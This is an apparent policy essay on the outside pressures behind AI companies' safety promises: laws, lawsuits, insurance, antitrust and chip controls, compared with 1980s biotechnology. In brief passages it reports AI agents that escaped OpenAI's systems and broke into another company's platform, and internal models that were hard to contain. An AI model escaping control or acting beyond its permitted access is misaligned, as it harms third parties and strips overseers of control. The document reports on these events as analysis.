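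*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The delay did not follow an incident. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a rival. Amodei announced the postponement less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when new shareholders had most reason to want speed.

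The delay is therefore evidence against the claim that commerce always wears caution down, though outsiders cannot check when training would otherwise have started. Eadicicco (2026) reported the halt to general releases on the same day in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The halt has so far been a smaller sacrifice, since Anthropic had released its newest models only three weeks earlier.

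Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. If the company trained such a model every four months, the rule could slow the cycle by at most about an eighth. Amodei describes it as a small first step towards a speed limit.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, but he still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. He argues that a company at the frontier can pull its competitors towards safer practices. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that staying ahead speeds up the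 field. Neither writer can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic, so the company's delays cannot settle the dispute.

### Staff who doubt, and staff who leave

Axios reported on November 24, 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the report, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

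Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. That would limit misuse by customers, but would not protect anyone from a model that escaped or sabotaged the company's own research. For those dangers, keeping the model internal would bypass the restraint, and the company could even gain by using it to improve the next model. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

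Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

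Resignations affect how hard it is for companies to abandon a restraint. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used the threat of leaving to bring Altman back after the board fired him. In 2026 some used their departures to demand more caution. Amodei claims that recruitment can also encourage caution. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name such practices to fit in.

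Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff in October to leave the frontier companies. But if they all left, the companies would lose people who might argue for the next pause, and outsiders would lose their most likely source of warnings.

### Withholding the cryptographic findings

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government first and would not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but restricted access to the findings and brought forward their own move to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027.

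Both companies have kept this restraint so far, though it became public only recently. It resembles the journal editors' embargo on fission papers in 1940, since a few organizations control the information and have government support. Secrecy may not last, because two laboratories reached such results independently and a third could do the same. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, called for careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research for that reason.

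The companies had little commercial reason to publish. They would have won scientific credit, but they depend on encryption to protect their customers and their models, so an attack could have harmed them too. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause their cryptographic research itself, which would have been a greater sacrifice. Their statement announced no such pause.

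### A field that was already commercial

Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2024, according to Stanford University's annual survey. In the other fields, people outside industry usually set the limit before companies arrived. The AI researchers who wrote the first detailed frameworks in 2023 worked for the companies that the frameworks would restrain, and the leading laboratories already had paying customers.

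This removes a source of pressure that mattered in biology. The NIH could withhold a university's grants, but no research agency pays for the training of GPT-6 or Claude. It also lets a company repeal its own rule. Myriad had never promised to keep BRCA testing within research. That limit came from geneticists, who could at least point out that the company was ignoring it. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, no separate profession had its own version of the promise still in force.

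One advantage of early commercial involvement is that the companies setting the limits can follow them. The academics who objected to embryo scoring had no control over the firms selling it, whereas OpenAI stopped its own training in September without having to persuade anyone else.

The greatest difficulty is getting independent evidence. Scientists outside industry could test polyoma DNA in mice and publish the results, which gave others a reason to accept looser rules for E. coli K-12. Outsiders can't repeat a frontier AI training run, and the public cannot use the models that worry employees most. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access like that of its own staff, which could let people without shares in the company judge whether a delay was long enough.

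## What outside pressure now backs AI companies' promises?

An outside evaluator can tell the public that Anthropic resumed training too soon, but cannot make the company stop. In the older fields, a limit that clearly cost somebody income lasted only when breaking it carried a credible threat of law or liability. AI companies now face such threats in Europe and California. The US government has so far opened investigations and made proposals, but has set no binding safety rules.

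### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act has put duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. A company can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice, which spells out the duties. Meta refused to sign the code but must still obey the Act.

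California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The California law makes a company's promises binding, but the company still writes them. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore did not stop Anthropic in February from withdrawing its promise to hold back unsafe models. The maximum penalty is also only $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in every ten and a half minutes.

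New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

### A "morally binding" accord

President Donald Trump has preferred promises to legislation. In late September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, submit to outside audits and have an independent board committee review their progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump himself called the commitment "morally binding".

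Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies must hire auditors by December 31 and that control standards and board reviews are scheduled for January. Outside certifiers seem to have done little to strengthen Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code. AI auditors could do better if they test the safeguards themselves and publish what they find, but a company that hires its own auditor can replace it.

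In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions open. Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations told the Senate in a letter that voluntary transparency would fall short without binding federal standards, and asked Congress to require independent audits.

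### Three bills in Congress

Congress has come about as far with AI as it did with recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. As of mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive".

In July two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a plan for uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state laws. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two newer proposals:

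| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Federal control over release | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developer needs approval first | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

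Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one with a Republican backer, Maloy. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately.

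The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats won control in the November elections, which improves the chances of a vote. But Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override a veto. A bill can influence companies without passing, as the recombinant DNA bills did.

### How a framework could become the standard of care

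To win a negligence case, an injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. No court has settled what reasonable care means in training a frontier model. In 1980 lawyers expected courts to use the NIH Guidelines to judge whether recombinant DNA work had been done with reasonable care. Courts could use AI companies' frameworks in the same way.

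If thieves stole a model's weights and used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers could show that the developer had not installed protections promised in its framework. Many American courts let a jury consider a company's own rules but don't treat them as the legal standard, because that would punish firms for setting strict rules. The lawyers would therefore also want to show that the protections were customary in the industry because other leading developers had promised and installed them too.

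Following industry custom is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Radios would have brought them a weather warning, but few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owners anyway, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A court could likewise decide that every AI developer's security was too weak.

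California's statute may strengthen such cases. The state's courts generally presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. No court has tested whether that presumption applies when a company breaks its AI framework.

The prospect of being sued over a framework also gives companies a reason to write vague ones. Anthropic's February rewrite of its framework left less for a future plaintiff to quote, whatever the company's reasons. Competition gives companies a reason to be specific, since a vague framework looks bad beside a rival's specific one.

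### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also enforce promises, because it polices unfair and deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be deceiving its customers. The FTC made this argument against Google over its tracking of Safari users.

Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on October 15 that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had confirmed it was looking into possible consumer protection violations. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

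The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order and then catch the company breaking it. Google had to pay in the Safari case because it was already under an order. The FTC also cannot use a deception case to punish a company for a promise it never made. It could instead argue that releasing a poorly controlled model is unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the benefits.

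### The lawsuits

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Their suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek court orders, but not damages, over unlawful or unfair business practices.

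Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". It also describes how agents escaped from OpenAI's systems in July and broke into another company's platform, which OpenAI discovered only days later.

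The plaintiffs probably won't get a complete halt. They must show that they themselves lost money or property, and a judge may think legislators should decide whether to ban a whole line of research. But the suit could force the companies to hand over internal documents about safety. It may also lead executives to say less about danger in public, though securities law requires listed companies to warn investors about serious risks.

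OpenAI also faces a class action over the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The lawyers, some of whom also represent the nonprofits, allege that OpenAI violated a California law against computer intrusion. Since January 2026, another California law has barred developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

This case is less ambitious than the nonprofits' suit and easier to prove. An escaped microbe might have been impossible to trace, but here the intruder, its owner and the victim are known, so the court can focus on whether OpenAI is responsible and what the damage was.

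### What insurers will not cover

Insurers can make a company careful, as fire insurers once did, but only if they would have to pay for the harm. In its October share prospectus, Anthropic wrote that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic amended the prospectus in November to warn that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk.

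Insurance can also fall short on smaller losses. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities, or promises to cover other people's legal losses. Businesses that use AI may also find gaps in their own policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, has offered optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI.

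Lawsuits cannot fully deter a disaster that is too large to insure, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a precaution costs $500 million and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000. It is worth buying, because it prevents $1 billion of expected harm. But it saves a company worth $1 trillion only $100 million in expected damages, so a company that considered only those damages would not buy it.

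Congress faced this problem with nuclear power. Under a 1957 law and later amendments, reactor operators must buy the private insurance available and share any costs above that coverage after an accident at any operator's reactor. In return, the law caps their total liability. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. AI developers have no similar arrangement for sharing accident costs.

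### Can rivals agree to slow down?

In September 2026, paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an unlawful deal among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

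The subscribers have a difficult case. American antitrust law requires an agreement, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to offer facts that suggest one, not just similar behaviour by rivals. Public statements by several chief executives in favour of a slower pace are weak evidence of a deal. Subscribers would also have to show that they got less for their money, though both Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November.

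An actual agreement to slow down would run a greater antitrust risk. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and left that question to Congress. AI companies that agreed to delay their models could expect courts to reject a safety defense too, and successful antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their losses.

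An antitrust exemption could help companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma by letting them lawfully agree to keep a safety rule and check that the others follow it. One precedent is the Defense Production Act, which protects agreements among competitors that the government sponsors and monitors. Officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

Opponents have good arguments too. A slowdown restricts what customers can buy, as a cartel does, and leading companies could use safety talks to agree on terms that newcomers cannot meet. Many useful exchanges, such as sharing a method for testing models, are probably legal already. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

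Antitrust guidance would remove companies' excuse for not talking to each other, but it would not protect a joint pause. An exemption would allow a pause but not require one. Companies would use it only if they expected to benefit, which is doubtful if most of the harm would fall on people outside the companies. A government limit on the pace of development, such as the SAFE AI Act would permit, avoids the antitrust problem because companies that obey the same legal order have not conspired.

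### Chips, clouds and Chinese rivals

AI has the narrowest chokepoints of any field considered here. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest features. Many developers also rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

Nvidia, Amazon, Google or Microsoft could demand proof of a safety audit before doing business with an AI developer, as Cambridge's lenders did with biotechnology firms. But the lenders were protecting their loans, whereas Nvidia profits from selling as many chips as it can. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so they would lose money by cutting those developers off. Google also competes with both developers, and if it refused to serve a rival on safety grounds, the rival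 might well sue. All four companies would earn less if they used their position to enforce caution, as Myriad would have with its BRCA monopoly.

The US government uses its control over the supply of advanced chips mainly to hold back China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has required licences since November 19, 2026 for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to chips they could not import. Enforcement is imperfect. At congressional hearings in December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had been unaware that a company called Megaspeed was diverting Nvidia chips to China.

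The export rules do not depend on whether an American developer follows its safety framework. Officials could in principle attach safety conditions to chips, but they would first need the legal authority to do so at home.

Chinese companies have signed no American accord, and they make the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once a model is downloaded, its developer cannot recall it and users can train away its safeguards. Chinese companies are only months behind the best American ones, so they might catch up if the American companies paused for a year. Anthropic's promise to delay dangerous work while it is clearly in the lead weakens as that gap closes.

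Export controls may widen American companies' lead over Chinese developers, which would give them more room to be careful. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses all access to foreign computing power. However, the controls also encourage China to build its own chips, and the more it makes, the less effective the controls become.

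The EU's exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk, so a Chinese company offering such a model in Europe has the same main safety duties as OpenAI. But the Commission would find it harder to collect a fine from a company with no European assets, and it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

### How closely does this resemble biotechnology around 1980?

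| Condition | Biotechnology companies around 1980 | AI companies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of law or liability | Stalled bills, possible lawsuits, drug approval | Laws in Europe and California, stalled bills, actual lawsuits |
| Chokepoint | Drug regulators and, in Cambridge, lenders | Chip makers and cloud companies, not used for safety |
| Cheap to keep | Mostly | Some safeguards are, but long delays are not |
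| Few actors | No | Yes in the United States, with more rivals abroad |
| Harm falls on the rule-breaker | Partly, through its own staff | Partly, through theft, sabotage and lawsuits |
| New evidence | Mostly reassuring | Often alarming |
| Revenue depends on a breach | Little | Heavily, where the limit delays a product |

AI today most resembles recombinant DNA around 1980 in the sources of pressure on companies. Then, as now, the federal government preferred voluntary compliance while a few states and cities went further, and companies saw little advantage in fighting the rules. AI companies have similar reasons to hire auditors and publish frameworks, and some of the legal threats they face are already stronger. EU law allows fines of 3 percent of revenue, whereas no comparable law allowed regulators to fine Genentech for ignoring the NIH Guidelines.

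Biotechnology firms never had to choose between following the recombinant DNA guidelines and selling their main product, and the rules became easier to follow as evidence on *E. coli* K-12 accumulated. AI developers are learning that some of their models are harder to control than they expected, so a serious safety rule could require them to withhold the product that investors are paying for. A company's willingness to fill in forms is poor evidence that it would withhold that product.

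The possible harm from AI is also larger than it was from recombinant DNA. Officials could have closed a leaking insulin plant and traced the exposed workers, but a model that copied itself or leaked to the public could spread too quickly for anyone to contain. Courts compensate people after an injury, which would be of little use in the catastrophe that Altman and Amodei have described.

AI's faster pace weakens the comparison further. The NIH adopted a scheme for companies about four years after issuing its guidelines, and by then the companies had barely begun to sell anything. If a developer trains a new frontier model every four months, it will train four more before most of the SAFE AI Act could take effect, even if Congress passed it tomorrow.
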